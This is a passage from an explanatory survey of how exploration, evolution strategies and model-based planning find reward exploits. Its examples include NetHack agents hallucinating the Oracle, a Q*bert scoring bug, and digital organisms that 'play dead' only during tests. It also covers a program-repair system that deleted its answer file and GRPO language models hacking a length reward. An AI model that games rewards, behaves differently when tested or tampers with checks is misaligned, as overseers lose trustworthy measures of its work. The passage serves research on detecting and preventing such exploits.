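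*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a clearer exploit in the same game. Its tree search, which favours situations it is still uncertain about, found a bug in a room with a rope and a rolling skull. If the agent jumps off the rope and touches the skull's platform while carrying a key, the game takes the key and awards points. The key in the first room reappears after a while, so the agent can fetch it and repeat this indefinitely. The researchers added a check that detects these rewards and discards any line of search that collects one.

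Nobody had documented this bug before, despite years of work on the game. An agent can only use it after getting the key, carrying it to the right room and making a particular jump. The epsilon-greedy agent that scored 0 never reached the key. Here directed exploration extended the search to an exploit that undirected exploration had no realistic chance of finding.

### Hallucinating the Oracle

Küttler and colleagues argue that Go-Explore would not work in NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, because the game generates a new dungeon for each game and an agent can rarely return to a situation it has seen. They also doubt that novelty bonuses would be enough, since almost everything in NetHack is new. One of their tasks was to find the Oracle, a character several levels down.

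Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, used a language model's preferences to direct exploration. They showed Llama 2 pairs of messages from the game, such as "The door opens.", and asked which one indicated better play. They then trained a smaller network on the answers to score each message, and the agent received the score as a bonus. To discourage repetition, they divided the bonus by the cube of the number of times the message had appeared in that playthrough, so the third appearance gave one twenty-seventh of the bonus for the first. In the Oracle task, the agent received this bonus plus a reward for finding the Oracle.

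The agent succeeded in about 30 percent of games, on a task where nobody had reported meaningful progress without human demonstrations. (Dharna and colleagues give the figure as 40 percent in their retelling.) But it almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose flesh causes hallucinations, which it killed and ate. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other characters. The agent then approached a monster without attacking it, and if the agent survived long enough, the monster would look like the Oracle. The software checked only what the nearby character looked like, so it marked the task complete.

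Agents with simpler exploration methods did not find this exploit. Klissarov and colleagues trained one agent on the task reward alone and others with three established novelty bonuses, including RND, and none made meaningful progress. A version of Motif that rewarded every message equally also failed, which suggests that the language model's preferences were essential. In the original experiments by Küttler and colleagues, agents trained for a billion steps, with and without RND, found the Oracle by any route in only one lucky episode.

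The agents without a novelty bonus also missed the intended solution, and adding a bonus doesn't always improve search. In the easier task of finding a staircase, the RND bonus raised the success rate by 16 percentage points for one type of character and lowered it by 13 for another.

According to Dharna and colleagues, Klissarov and colleagues, who created Motif, suspected that its bonus had made the search powerful enough to reach rarer parts of the game. The agents' behaviour supports this. On the standard task of maximizing the game score, agents trained only on Motif's bonus killed more monsters and lived longer than agents trained on the score. Hunting for a yellow mold takes the same skills. The bonus trained the agent to survive long enough to find a flaw in the other reward, and that reward then reinforced the trick. The bonus itself did not reward hallucinating the Oracle, and the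 agent did not have to game it. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards can together produce a misalignment that neither causes alone.

The same kind of search could also find the real Oracle. Klissarov and colleagues reworded the instructions to Llama 2 without much changing their meaning. This changed the bonus only slightly, but it was enough for the agent to learn to go down through the dungeon as intended. Even with the original wording, the agent sometimes solved a version of the task that didn't count success while hallucinating, though less often than it had "solved" the flawed version.

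Bonuses produced by the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 led to success on the flawed task much more consistently than bonuses from the 13- and 7-billion-parameter versions. If the successes with the smaller models also came from hallucination, better guidance made an exploit more frequent.

Another result from the same experiments points the other way. NetHack players start with a pet, and killing it increases the game score. Agents trained on the score killed their pets 99.4 percent of the time, while agents trained only on Motif's bonus did so 33.4 percent of the time and still scored higher. But the agents trained only on the bonus received no reward for the score, so they had a different specification as well as a different way of exploring. Any comparison between agents with and without a bonus has this problem, because the bonus changes what training rewards as well as where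 the agent goes.

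## Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search also makes random changes, but to the agent itself rather than to its next move. A candidate can be anything a computer can copy with small errors, such as the body plan of a simulated creature, a program, or the weights of a neural network (the numbers that determine what it computes).

### Copying the best or averaging them

A genetic algorithm selects individual candidates by score. It copies the best ones, mutates the copies and often mixes parts of two parents. Many versions also carry the best candidate forward unchanged, a rule called elitism, so a high-scoring candidate found by luck survives until another scores higher.

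Evolution strategies (ES), which date from the 1970s, blend candidates instead. The versions that researchers now use on neural networks keep one central set of weights, θ. In each generation they make N variants by adding random noise to every weight, score each variant, and move the centre towards those that did well. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, apply this update to language models:

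θ_new = θ + α × (1/N) × Σ z_i ε_i

Variant i has the weights θ + σε_i, where ε_i is random noise and σ sets the size of the noise. Its score, z_i, is its reward minus the population's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. The update therefore moves the centre, θ, towards variants with above-average rewards and away from those with below-average rewards, and α sets the size of the step.

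Suppose one variant out of 30 happens to find an exploit and the other 29 all get the same lower reward. A genetic algorithm would copy that variant whole. In an evolution strategy, the variant's z is √29, or about 5.4, however large its reward. With α at half of σ, as Qiu and colleagues set it, the centre moves only about 9 percent of the way towards that variant. If the exploit needs almost exactly those weights, the new centre won't have it, and probably nothing in the next generation will either.

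### Scoring a whole run

Evolution strategies (ES) use only one number from each run of a candidate, its total reward. Reinforcement learning usually assigns credit to individual actions and often discounts later rewards. ES does neither, so an exploit that loses points early and gains many much later scores as well as one that reaches the same total immediately.

In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used evolution to train networks to play eight Atari games. They let each game continue after the player's first death so that the search could find strategies that span several lives. Reinforcement learning researchers sometimes clip large rewards, but they did not, and the agents pursued large rewards, sometimes instead of the game's main objective. In Alien, the agent learned to grab an item that made it invincible and go to the place where enemies appear, where it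 collected points for killing them. It couldn't tell when the invincibility ran out. A designer can clip rewards or stop at the first death with either evolution or reinforcement learning, so not all of this behavior is due to evolution.

ES also gets very little information from each run of a policy, only a single number. In Seaquest, most ES training runs produced an agent that dived to the bottom of the sea, shot left and right, and soon died because it didn't respond to its falling oxygen. This policy scores much better than random play, and Chrabaszcz and colleagues think ES has difficulty escaping it. A search stuck there can't find exploits that require staying alive, and it can't learn to play the game well.

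Random mutation has no knowledge of human conventions either. A person designing a brake takes it for granted that the passengers should survive, but a mutation that makes the brake lethal is as likely as one that makes it gentle, if both are the same size. The score has to rule out everything that a sensible engineer would never try. (This changes when a language model writes the mutations.)

### Twitching, overflow and playing dead

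*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, an anthology by Lehman and colleagues, describes exploits that evolution reached by quite different routes. Karl Sims, whose falling towers appeared earlier, also evolved creatures to swim. His simulator calculated their motion in small time steps, using a method accurate enough for ordinary movement but which accumulated errors when something moved fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the resulting errors gave them free energy that let them swim at impossible speeds. This exploit was probably easy to reach step by step, since a slightly faster twitch would give a slightly larger push.

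In 1998, Robert Feldt was evolving programs to brake landing aircraft, using a score that favoured putting little force on the plane. Some of the programs exploited a measurement flaw by applying a force so large that the number overflowed, or became too big for the computer to store, and the simulator recorded it as zero. They got a perfect score for landings that would have killed the pilot. There is no gradual path to this exploit, because a moderately stronger force scores worse than a gentle one. The search had to jump past the forces that score poorly, which is easier with programs than with bodies because a single edit to a program can make a number thousands of times larger.

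Charles Ofria worked with digital organisms, short programs that copy themselves and compete for space. To stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, he had his system pause after every mutation, measure the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and delete it if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then rose. The organisms had evolved to "play dead" when they received inputs that occurred only in the test. Ofria then randomised the test inputs so that they resembled those in the main environment. The organisms evolved to randomise whether they performed the tasks that sped up their copying, so some passed the test and copied themselves quickly afterwards.

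These organisms left more copies if they got past the test, although nobody had rewarded them for beating it. In another case from the anthology, an evolutionary program-repair system tampered with a test directly by deleting the file that held the correct answers.

The random strategy worked because Ofria's system tested each mutant only once. An organism that behaves innocently half of the time has a 1 in 2 chance of passing one test, but only a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten independent tests. The best-documented ES exploit, which comes from an Atari game, shows the same weakness in single tests.

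### The bug in Q*bert

In Q*bert, the player hops between platforms to change their colour and completes a level by changing them all. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained a network with about 1.7 million weights to play it. In each generation, their ES created 798 offspring, ran each one through a single game, and moved the centre towards a weighted average of the best 50. They did three training runs, each on 400 processors for 10 hours, then tested each final network on 30 games. Every game began with up to 30 idle moves to vary the starting situation. They also trained three networks with their own version of OpenAI's more elaborate ES.

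| Run, from best to worst | Simple ES, average score | OpenAI's ES, average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 263,242 | 12,775 |
| 2 | 16,673 | 5,075 |
| 3 | 5,137 | 4,300 |

The network from the best run completes the first level and then jumps from platform to platform, seemingly at random. The game doesn't move on to the second level. Instead, the platforms start to blink, and the score climbs to almost 1 million before time runs out. Chrabaszcz and colleagues didn't know why this happens.

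The same network got a low score in 22 of the 30 games, depending on how the game started. Its scores of nearly a million in the other eight games contribute roughly 263,000 to the average, which is almost all of it. The search found the exploit in one of three training runs, and the exploit then worked in 27 percent of games. Three runs are too few to estimate the discovery rate, since one success in three is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1 and 91 percent. The difference from OpenAI's ES, which found the bug in none of its three runs, could easily be chance.

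More search did make a difference. With about a fifth of the computation, none of the three simple ES runs averaged more than 8,000 points. The network also had to complete the first level before it could trigger the bug, so this is another exploit that a weak player would not have reached.

Selection could keep a trick that usually fails because each offspring played only one game and selection depended only on the order of the scores. If the offspring near the end of training triggered the bug as often as the final network did, in just over a quarter of games, about 213 of the 798 in each generation would have received the large score it gives. That is more than enough to fill all 50 parent places.

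The same algorithm also found an exploit in Q*bert that doesn't depend on a bug. The agent waits until an enemy is right next to it, then jumps off the platform. The enemy follows and dies, and the agent loses a life but earns enough points to gain a new one. The agent keeps repeating this instead of finishing the level. Whole-run scoring suits this exploit because the agent loses a life first but still ends up with a higher total score.

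### Short answers

The clearest evidence that evolution can avoid an exploit comes from Qiu and colleagues, who revised their paper in February 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, to give short answers. The reward was

R = −|length of the response − length of the shortest correct answer|

with length counted in characters. Nothing in the reward checked whether the answer was right. There were only two training prompts, "Solve: 3 + 5 =" and a question about whether penguins can fly, and eight other prompts for evaluation.

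Qiu and colleagues compared ES with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method for language models. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, compares each response's reward with the group's average, and makes the words in the better responses more likely. Both methods generated 30 responses per prompt in each of 1,000 rounds, and Qiu and colleagues ran each setting with four random seeds.

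Designers often add a penalty to GRPO for drifting away from the original model. They measure the drift by the KL divergence, which is the average, over the trained model's own outputs, of

log(probability under the trained model / probability under the original model)

The penalty is zero if the two models agree completely, and its weight, β, sets how strongly it discourages drift. Without a penalty, or with β at 0.01, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols instead of words. Larger values of β prevented this. ES never produced nonsense, even though it had no penalty.

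| Method | β | Average reward (maximum 1) | Average KL | Nonsense in some runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 | 0.861 | Yes |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | Yes |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | No |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | No |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | none | 0.889 | 0.274 | No |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | none | 0.919 | 0.813 | No |

The averages leave out the runs that produced nonsense.

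The experiment by Qiu and colleagues is small, with only 12 ES runs (four seeds at each of three noise levels). If ES produced nonsense in 22 percent of runs, all 12 would still be clean about one time in 20.

The exploit also scored no higher than the correct answer. The answer to 3 + 5 is one character long, so "8" and any single stray symbol both receive the full reward. ES found the correct solution, but the experiment doesn't show what it would do if the exploit scored higher.

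### Good neighbours or a smaller change

Qiu and colleagues explain the result by what ES optimizes. GRPO looks for one set of weights with a high reward. ES in effect maximizes the average reward of a whole cloud of variants around the centre:

F_σ(θ) = average of F(θ + σε) over random noise ε

A hacked solution, they argue, usually isn't surrounded by other good solutions, so its cloud has a low average.

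Suppose an exploit earns 1.0, but only one in ten of its neighbours also uses it and the rest earn 0.3. Its cloud averages 0.37, so ES moves towards an intended solution that earns 0.9 and has neighbours averaging 0.85. But if nearly every neighbour also uses the exploit, its cloud averages close to 1.0 and ES moves towards the exploit instead. The explanation therefore depends on exploits being narrower than intended solutions, and Qiu and colleagues didn't measure this for their nonsense-producing models. They also say that direct evidence is still missing for their broader hypothesis that ES does better because it smooths out a jagged reward.

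Another possible explanation is that ES changed the model less, and a model that stays close to the original keeps using words. The KL figures give this some support. Both ES settings caused less drift from the original model than any GRPO setting, and the gentler one caused less by a factor of three or more.

But drift alone doesn't seem to produce nonsense. The GRPO models with β at 0.0167 drifted about twice as far as the ES models with the higher noise level, yet none of those GRPO models hacked the reward. The clean runs of GRPO without a penalty had an average KL of 0.861, close to the 0.813 for ES, but other GRPO runs without a penalty produced nonsense.

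The KL figures for the runs that hacked are missing. They were probably high, but that wouldn't show whether drift caused the nonsense, because producing nonsense itself raises the KL. If the original model gives a symbol a probability of one in a million and the trained model always produces it, that symbol alone contributes about 13.8. Testing whether drift was the cause would require measuring it just before the nonsense began, or comparing ES and GRPO models that had drifted equally far.

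Qiu and colleagues also offer an explanation that doesn't depend on neighbourhoods. GRPO samples every word from the model's probabilities, so it has many chances to produce an odd symbol, which training then reinforces directly. ES adds noise to the weights before the response begins, so an odd symbol appears only if the noise changes the model enough to make that symbol its most likely choice. On this account, ES rarely produces the exploit at all, whereas on the neighbourhood account it might produce the exploit but wouldn't keep it.

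One could distinguish these explanations by adding ES noise to the weights of a GRPO model that produces nonsense. If the reward collapsed, the exploit would be as narrow as Qiu and colleagues suppose. If the reward held up, ES would probably have kept the exploit if it had found it.

### What the 2026 comparisons add

Several groups have since compared ES and GRPO on tasks with checkable answers, mostly mathematics. These comparisons test the idea that ES leaves a model largely unchanged, though they don't retest the conciseness result. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on four tasks. GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by a few percentage points, whereas Qiu and colleagues had found a clear advantage for ES on one of the same tasks. ES also moved the weights about 1,000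 times further than GRPO did. During training, the ES model got worse at HellaSwag, a common-sense test outside its training tasks, while the GRPO model stayed stable.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found that ES moved the weights of a 4-billion-weight model 87 to 107 times further than GRPO, and they can explain why. Most directions in the space of weights have almost no effect on the reward. Along those directions ES just adds up random noise, so after T steps with d weights the expected squared distance from the start is

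α² × T × d / N

With their settings (α = 0.00075, T = 100, N = 30), this gives a distance of about 87, close to the 87.3 they measured after the first task. Nearly all of the movement is therefore a random walk that does little to improve performance on the task.

ES doesn't move the weights less than GRPO, and distance in weights is a poor guide to how much behaviour has changed. The evidence on outputs is mixed. On an arithmetic puzzle, Hoy and colleagues measured a KL of 0.21 for ES and 0.38 for GRPO, which fits what Qiu and colleagues saw. But when they trained the models on several subjects in turn, ES caused more change in subjects it wasn't training on. Mathematics training shifted the models' chemistry answers by a median of 0.31 with ES and 0.01 with GRPO. ES doesn't guarantee a low KL, so an explanation of the conciseness result that relies on one may not carry over to other tasks.

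Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, dispute part of the case against ES. They attribute the forgetting in earlier experiments to overfitting on small training sets, and found that ES models largely kept their other abilities under suitable settings. They also compared how much each method narrows the range of a model's answers. In 15 of 18 comparisons after training on school mathematics, GRPO left the model less likely than the original to get at least one correct answer in 16 attempts, and also in 32. ES raised these chances on average, but GRPO raised single-attempt accuracy more.

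ES thus seems less prone to lock-in. It doesn't follow that it is less likely to come across exploits. Ba and colleagues prove that if N variants have different chances p_i of answering correctly, one sample from each is at least as likely to include a correct answer as N samples from a single model with the average chance:

1 − Π(1 − p_i) ≥ 1 − (1 − p̄)^N

The proof applies to any kind of answer, so a varied population is also good at finding rare exploits. If one variant in ten produces an exploit half of the time and the other nine never do, one sample from each variant has a 50 percent chance of finding it. Ten samples from a single model with the same average rate, 5 percent, have about a 40 percent chance.

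Qiu and colleagues repeat on a later poster that ES has less tendency towards reward hacking, with the conciseness experiment as the evidence.

### Rewarding different behaviour

Some evolutionary searches aim for variety on purpose. In novelty search, a candidate's score is how much its behaviour differs from what the search has already seen, usually the average distance to its k nearest neighbours:

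novelty(x) = (1/k) × Σ distance(x, neighbour_i)

The designer chooses how to describe behaviour, for instance by where a robot ends up. Quality-diversity search uses this description to divide possible behaviours into niches, and keeps the candidate with the best task score in each. The six-legged robot that walked on its elbows came from a search of this kind, which looked for the fastest gait in every niche, including the one with no foot contact.

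Encouraging diversity can free a stuck search. Chrabaszcz and colleagues point to work by Edoardo Conti and others at Uber, who added novelty and quality-diversity criteria to ES to get it out of dead ends like the one in Seaquest. These criteria can lead a search from a crude exploit to the intended solution, but they can also lead it from the intended solution to an exploit it would otherwise have missed.

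Mathias Nilsen's thesis at the University of Oslo tested whether diversity helps against reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward. He ran four evolutionary algorithms on small tasks that allowed tampering. Whether the algorithms found trustworthy solutions depended heavily on how well they preserved diversity, and those that searched for diverse behaviour did best. Human knowledge about the task made safe solutions better and more reliable, but the algorithms could find some safe solutions with very little of that knowledge.

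These algorithms succeed by returning a collection in which at least one solution is safe. The collection can also contain tampering solutions, which may well have the highest observed scores. Someone still has to look through the results and choose, because a designer who automatically takes the top scorer gains nothing from the variety. How the designer describes behaviour also matters, because it determines whether tampering and honest solutions fall into different niches. Both survive if they do, but if they share a niche, the one with the higher observed score replaces the other.

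### Which designs keep fragile exploits

An exploit can be fragile because it stops working when the weights change slightly, or because it works only from certain starting situations. ES guards against the first kind of fragility, since it moves towards regions where many variants do well. But the Q*bert exploit had the second kind, working only from certain starting situations. In their work on ES, Joel Lehman and others had left open whether making a policy tolerate noise in its weights also makes it tolerate changes in the environment. Chrabaszcz and colleagues found that it didn't in some of their games.

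| Design | Exploit that breaks when the weights change | Exploit that works from only some starts |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm with elitism, one run per candidate | Kept as an exact copy | Kept after one lucky run |
| ES, one run per candidate | Mostly lost | Can take over, as in Q*bert |
| Selection by average score over many runs | Depends on the algorithm | Kept if it pays enough |
| Selection by median score over many runs | Depends on the algorithm | Lost if it usually fails |
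| Quality-diversity search | Kept if it is the best in its niche | Kept if it is the best in its niche |

An elitist genetic algorithm that never rescores its champion is the most likely to keep fragile exploits of both kinds. If a network exploited the Q*bert bug in a single lucky game, the algorithm would keep that network and its score of almost a million until another network scored higher. Rescoring the champion every generation would expose its fragility about three-quarters of the time.

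Averaging over more games would not have stopped the search from selecting the bug in Q*bert. The network that used the bug averaged 263,242 points over 30 games, while the next best averaged 16,673. The next-best network had the higher median score, because the bug fails in most games.

Even the median requires many games per offspring when the population is large. If each of 798 offspring plays five games and triggers the bug in 27 percent of them, about 97 will trigger it at least three times and have a jackpot as their median score, which is still enough to fill all 50 parent places. With 51 games each, fewer than one offspring per generation would have a jackpot median by chance, but the search would need 51 times as much computation as with one game each.

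A strict filter also discards good solutions. The best Breakout agent that Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained dug a hole through one side of the wall and sent the ball behind it, which is how strong players win. That agent, too, lost quickly from some starting situations, so a strict filter would reject it. An exploit that works from almost any start and survives small changes to the weights will pass all of these filters, because it scores as consistently as a reliable intended solution.

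## Planning with a simulator or a learned model

A planner does much of its trial and error in a model, either an exact simulator or a learned neural network, rather than in the real task. This lets it discard thousands of candidates without trying them for real, but it selects on predicted scores, which may be wrong.

### The cross-entropy method

In Go, a planner can look ahead along a tree of possible moves, and a similar tree search can explore a language model's possible answers. A robot's actions are harder to list, because each joint can turn by any amount. For such problems, researchers often use the cross-entropy method (CEM), which searches over whole sequences of actions. It starts with a broad probability distribution over sequences, usually a bell curve for each action, and then repeats four steps:

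1. Draw a few hundred action sequences from the distribution.
2. Use the model to predict the outcome of each sequence, and score it.
3. Keep the sequences with the best scores, for example the top tenth.
4. Refit the distribution to those sequences, so that its mean and spread match theirs.

Suppose a plan consists of a single push, and the first round draws pushes between −5 and 5. If the best ones lie between 3 and 5, the next round draws from a much narrower range around 4. After a fixed number of rounds, the planner typically returns the mean of the final distribution. CEM works much like the evolution strategy that found the Q*bert bug, but it searches over action sequences instead of network weights and tests them in a model instead of the game.

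Refitting makes CEM a better search than drawing sequences at random. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018) compared the two methods on HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, using the simulator itself as the model. Random search drew 2,500 candidate sequences at once, while CEM drew five batches of 500 and refitted after each. CEM scored significantly higher.

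Many systems carry out only part of a plan, observe the result and plan again. This method, called model predictive control, gives the system a chance to recover from a bad plan.

### Exploits and model exploitation

A plan that scores well both in the model and in the task without doing what the designers intended is an exploit of the specification. A plan can also score well only in the model, because the model's predictions are wrong for that plan. Finding such a plan is called model exploitation.

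| Plan | Predicted score | Observed score | Intended score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended solution | High | High | High |
| Exploit of the specification | High | High | Low |
| Model exploitation | High | Low | Low |

Designers can detect model exploitation by carrying out the plan and checking whether it scores lower than the model predicted. This check does not detect an exploit of the specification, which achieves its predicted score. Many systems retrain their models on the results of their own plans. Retraining should reduce model exploitation over time, because the results of failed plans can correct the model. But it can also make an exploit of the specification easier to plan, because the results of a successful exploit confirm the model's predictions.

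In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) describe a planner that found an exploit in a learned model that also earned reward in the actual task. They used PETS, which trains several neural networks to predict the result of each action and plans with CEM, and they automatically tuned settings such as the networks' learning rate. In the HalfCheetah task, the reward depends on how fast the runner moves forward.

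With the same 300 trials per run, tuned settings achieved a final score about ten times that of an expert's hand-picked settings. Some of the tuned agents learned to cartwheel continuously, which was much faster than running. Some agents went so fast that a number overflowed and the simulator broke.

If the simulated race is the task, the cartwheel is an exploit that achieves a real score. If the designers want to control a physical robot, the simulator is only a model, and the cartwheel is model exploitation that may fail in reality. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the cheetah study, argues in Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* that differences between simulators and the physical world prevent some of the most exploitative behaviour in robots. He argues that an agent handling email or bank accounts has no such protection, because the digital environment is the real one.

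### What the model has to represent

A planner can find an exploit that it has never tried. If an exploit requires ten exact moves, with four possible actions at each, random exploration finds it only about once in a million attempts. A planner with an exact simulator could check all 1,048,576 sequences in simulation and use the exploit on its first real attempt. But it would have to look at least ten moves ahead, and its model would have to predict the reward at the end.

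An exact simulator contains every bug in the task. A planner that used the Atari software as its model could in principle come across the Q*bert bug. A neural network trained only on ordinary games, in which the bug never appeared, would have no basis for predicting it. A learned model therefore tends to leave out rare flaws in the task, while adding errors of its own.

The cheetah experiments fit this account. One of the tuning methods used backtracking, which returned an agent to an earlier checkpoint when its performance dropped sharply. All the agents tuned this way learned to run fast, but none learned to cartwheel. Zhang and colleagues explain that a cheetah has to fall over before it can learn to roll, and backtracking replaced the agents that stumbled or fell. The agents' models may therefore have had too little data about falling to predict that it could lead to more reward, although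 nobody checked those predictions directly. Backtracking would also have blocked an intended solution that started with a drop in reward.

### Doom inside a learned model

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes the best-known early case of model exploitation. The task is a version of the video game Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

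Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played with random actions. They trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and a second to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. Together the networks formed a learned version of the game, which they called a dream. They then trained a small controller with 1,088 weights entirely inside the dream and tested it in the real game.

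In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the monsters in the dream from shooting any fireballs in some runs. When a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that made it disappear. This does not work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller received the prediction network's hidden state, the internal memory the network uses to make its next prediction. They compare this to letting a player see the game engine's memory.

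The controller chose each action directly from the compressed frame and the hidden state, without looking ahead, so this was not planning in the strict sense. CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that also adapts the shape of its random noise, trained the controller by running candidates in the dream. This was therefore evolutionary search inside a model, but selection relied on predicted scores, as it does in planning.

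Ha and Schmidhuber made the trick harder to find by raising the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its predictions are. They trained controllers at five temperatures and measured their average scores:

| Temperature | Score in the dream | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
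| Random actions | – | 210 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller scored almost perfectly in the dream but slightly worse than random play in the real game. The monsters in that dream didn't shoot no matter what the agent did, so almost any controller would have scored well, and the scores gave little basis for selection. The controller that extinguished fireballs is a clearer case of a search finding a trick, but Ha and Schmidhuber don't give a separate score for it.

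With more randomness, a trick that depends on one precise prediction often fails, and the controller has to handle a wider range of fireballs. The controller scored best in the real game after training at a temperature of 1.15, where the dream was harder than the game. At 1.30, the dream was so hard that the controller learned less.

### More planning, worse plans

Ha and Schmidhuber changed the model but not the search. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) instead varied how long a planner searched with the same model. They tested publicly released world models that predict compressed features of future images. In a task called Wall, the agent starts in one of two rooms and has to reach a position shown in a goal image, which may require going through the door between the rooms. The planner scores plans by their predicted distance from the goal, so lower is better.

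CEM sampled 300 action sequences in each of 30 iterations and refitted its distribution to the best 30. After every iteration, Tian and colleagues also ran the current plan in the simulator on 148 problems. The predicted cost kept falling, but the success rate peaked at 56 percent after 11 iterations and fell to 39 percent after 30, and to 28 percent after 60 in a longer search.

Some candidates get a low predicted cost because they would work, and others only because the model is wrong about them. A longer search finds more of both. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is a failing plan that the model rates as perfect. If the candidates were independent, a planner would have a 26 percent chance of drawing at least one such plan among 300 candidates and a 99.99 percent chance among 9,000. CEM's candidates aren't independent, and refitting can make a misjudged plan more common once it has appeared.

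Tian and colleagues measured how the model's errors increasingly determined the ranking of candidates. At iteration 10, the difference in true cost between two candidates was on average 85 percent of the difference in predicted cost. By iteration 20 it was 44 percent, so model error made up more than half of the predicted difference.

They call a plan adversarial if the model predicts success but the plan fails. The term comes from adversarial examples, which are images optimized to fool an image classifier. A planner's adversarial rate is the share of problems its final plan fails, out of those its plan solved after some iteration. On Wall, CEM had a working plan at some point for 122 of the 148 problems, but its final plan failed on 64 of those, a rate of 52 percent.

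Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. Some used MPPI, a related planner that averages its samples and gives more weight to those with a lower predicted cost. Seven of the 13 combinations lost between 14 and 68 percent of the problems they had solved:

| Task and world model | Adversarial rate with CEM | Adversarial rate with MPPI |
|---|---|---|
| Wall, DINO-WM | 52% (lost 64 of 122) | 68% (lost 75 of 111) |
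| Wall, JEPA-WM | 14% (lost 15 of 104) | 32% (lost 35 of 110) |
| Cube, LeWM | 16% (lost 25 of 152) | 17% (lost 25 of 151) |
| Reacher, LeWM | 47% (lost 64 of 137) | Not tested |

The other six combinations lost at most 8 percent, and two of them lost nothing.

Carrying out 30 plans per problem gives a planner 30 chances to succeed by luck, which could inflate these rates. But luck alone wouldn't explain why the failing plan had a lower predicted cost than an earlier working plan on every problem where Tian and colleagues could compare the two. There were 61 such problems on Wall and 21 on Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a cube.

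A fault in the training data also contributed heavily to the result on Wall. In the images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions recorded only one. The model therefore underestimated how far actions would move the agent, and CEM found plans that exploited this error with oversized actions. The model's error on held-out data looked normal, so the usual check did not reveal the fault. When Tian and colleagues retrained the model on corrected positions, CEM's success rate rose to 82 percent and its adversarial rate fell to 5 percent. They identify no comparable fault that would explain the rates on Cube and Reacher.

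### Checking a plan against its own prediction

The model's predictions are little help in finding the bad plans. On Wall, the predicted cost distinguished plans that still worked from plans that had stopped working about as well as chance. Limiting actions to the range in the training data raised CEM's success on Wall to 52 percent. On Cube, success went from 64 to 61 percent, because the failing plans there combined ordinary actions in ways that the model mispredicted.

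Tian and colleagues therefore added a "round-trip check" to the planner. They trained a small network on real data to look at two consecutive states and estimate the action that led from one to the other. During planning, this network looks at the states that the model predicts and estimates the actions behind them. The check compares these estimates with the actions in the plan and adds a penalty for any mismatch:

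new cost = predicted cost + λ × average squared mismatch

The weight λ sets how much the mismatch counts. The world models predict one state for every block of five actions, and many different blocks lead to the same state. The network therefore estimates only the sum of the five actions, which the states before and after the block determine in tasks like Wall.

With the check, CEM's success on Wall rose from 39 to 76 percent and its adversarial rate fell from 52 to 10 percent, without correcting the training data. On Cube, success rose from 64 to 79 percent. MPPI with JEPA-WM on Wall reached the highest success rate, rising from 56 to 94 percent. On Reacher, where forces on an arm's joints have more complicated effects, success rose only from 37 to 41 percent. The check added 0.2 to 3.1 percent to planning time in the main experiments.

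The check did not significantly help any of the six combinations with low adversarial rates, and in one, success fell from 67 to 52 percent. The check is also unlikely to stop an exploit of the specification. If the model correctly predicts that an exploit will work, the planned actions match the predicted states, so the plan passes.

Replanning can also make up for bad plans. The released version of the Wall task stops each search after 10 iterations and lets the agent plan again. In that version, CEM solved 88 percent of problems by its second plan without the check and 89 percent with it. On Cube, the check raised success from 70 to 81 percent even with replanning.

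### Why an imperfect model can mislead

The experiments by Tian and colleagues cover particular models. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks whether any imperfect model can be safe to plan with. Its definition concerns transition models, which give the probability of each next state after each action. Let J_T(π) be the expected total reward of policy π if T is the true transition model, and J_T′(π) its expected reward according to a learned model T′. The pair is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

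J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

In reality π is better, but the learned model ranks π′ higher.

A two-state example from the paper's proofs illustrates this. The agent earns 1 point for every step it spends in the first state and nothing in the second, which it can never leave. In reality, action A always keeps it in the first state, and action B sends it to the second with probability 0.1. The learned model swaps the effects of the two actions, so its probabilities are off by only 0.1. If each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, always choosing A is really worth 10 points and always choosing B is worth 5.26. The model reverses these values, so a planner that uses it chooses B and loses nearly half of the available reward.

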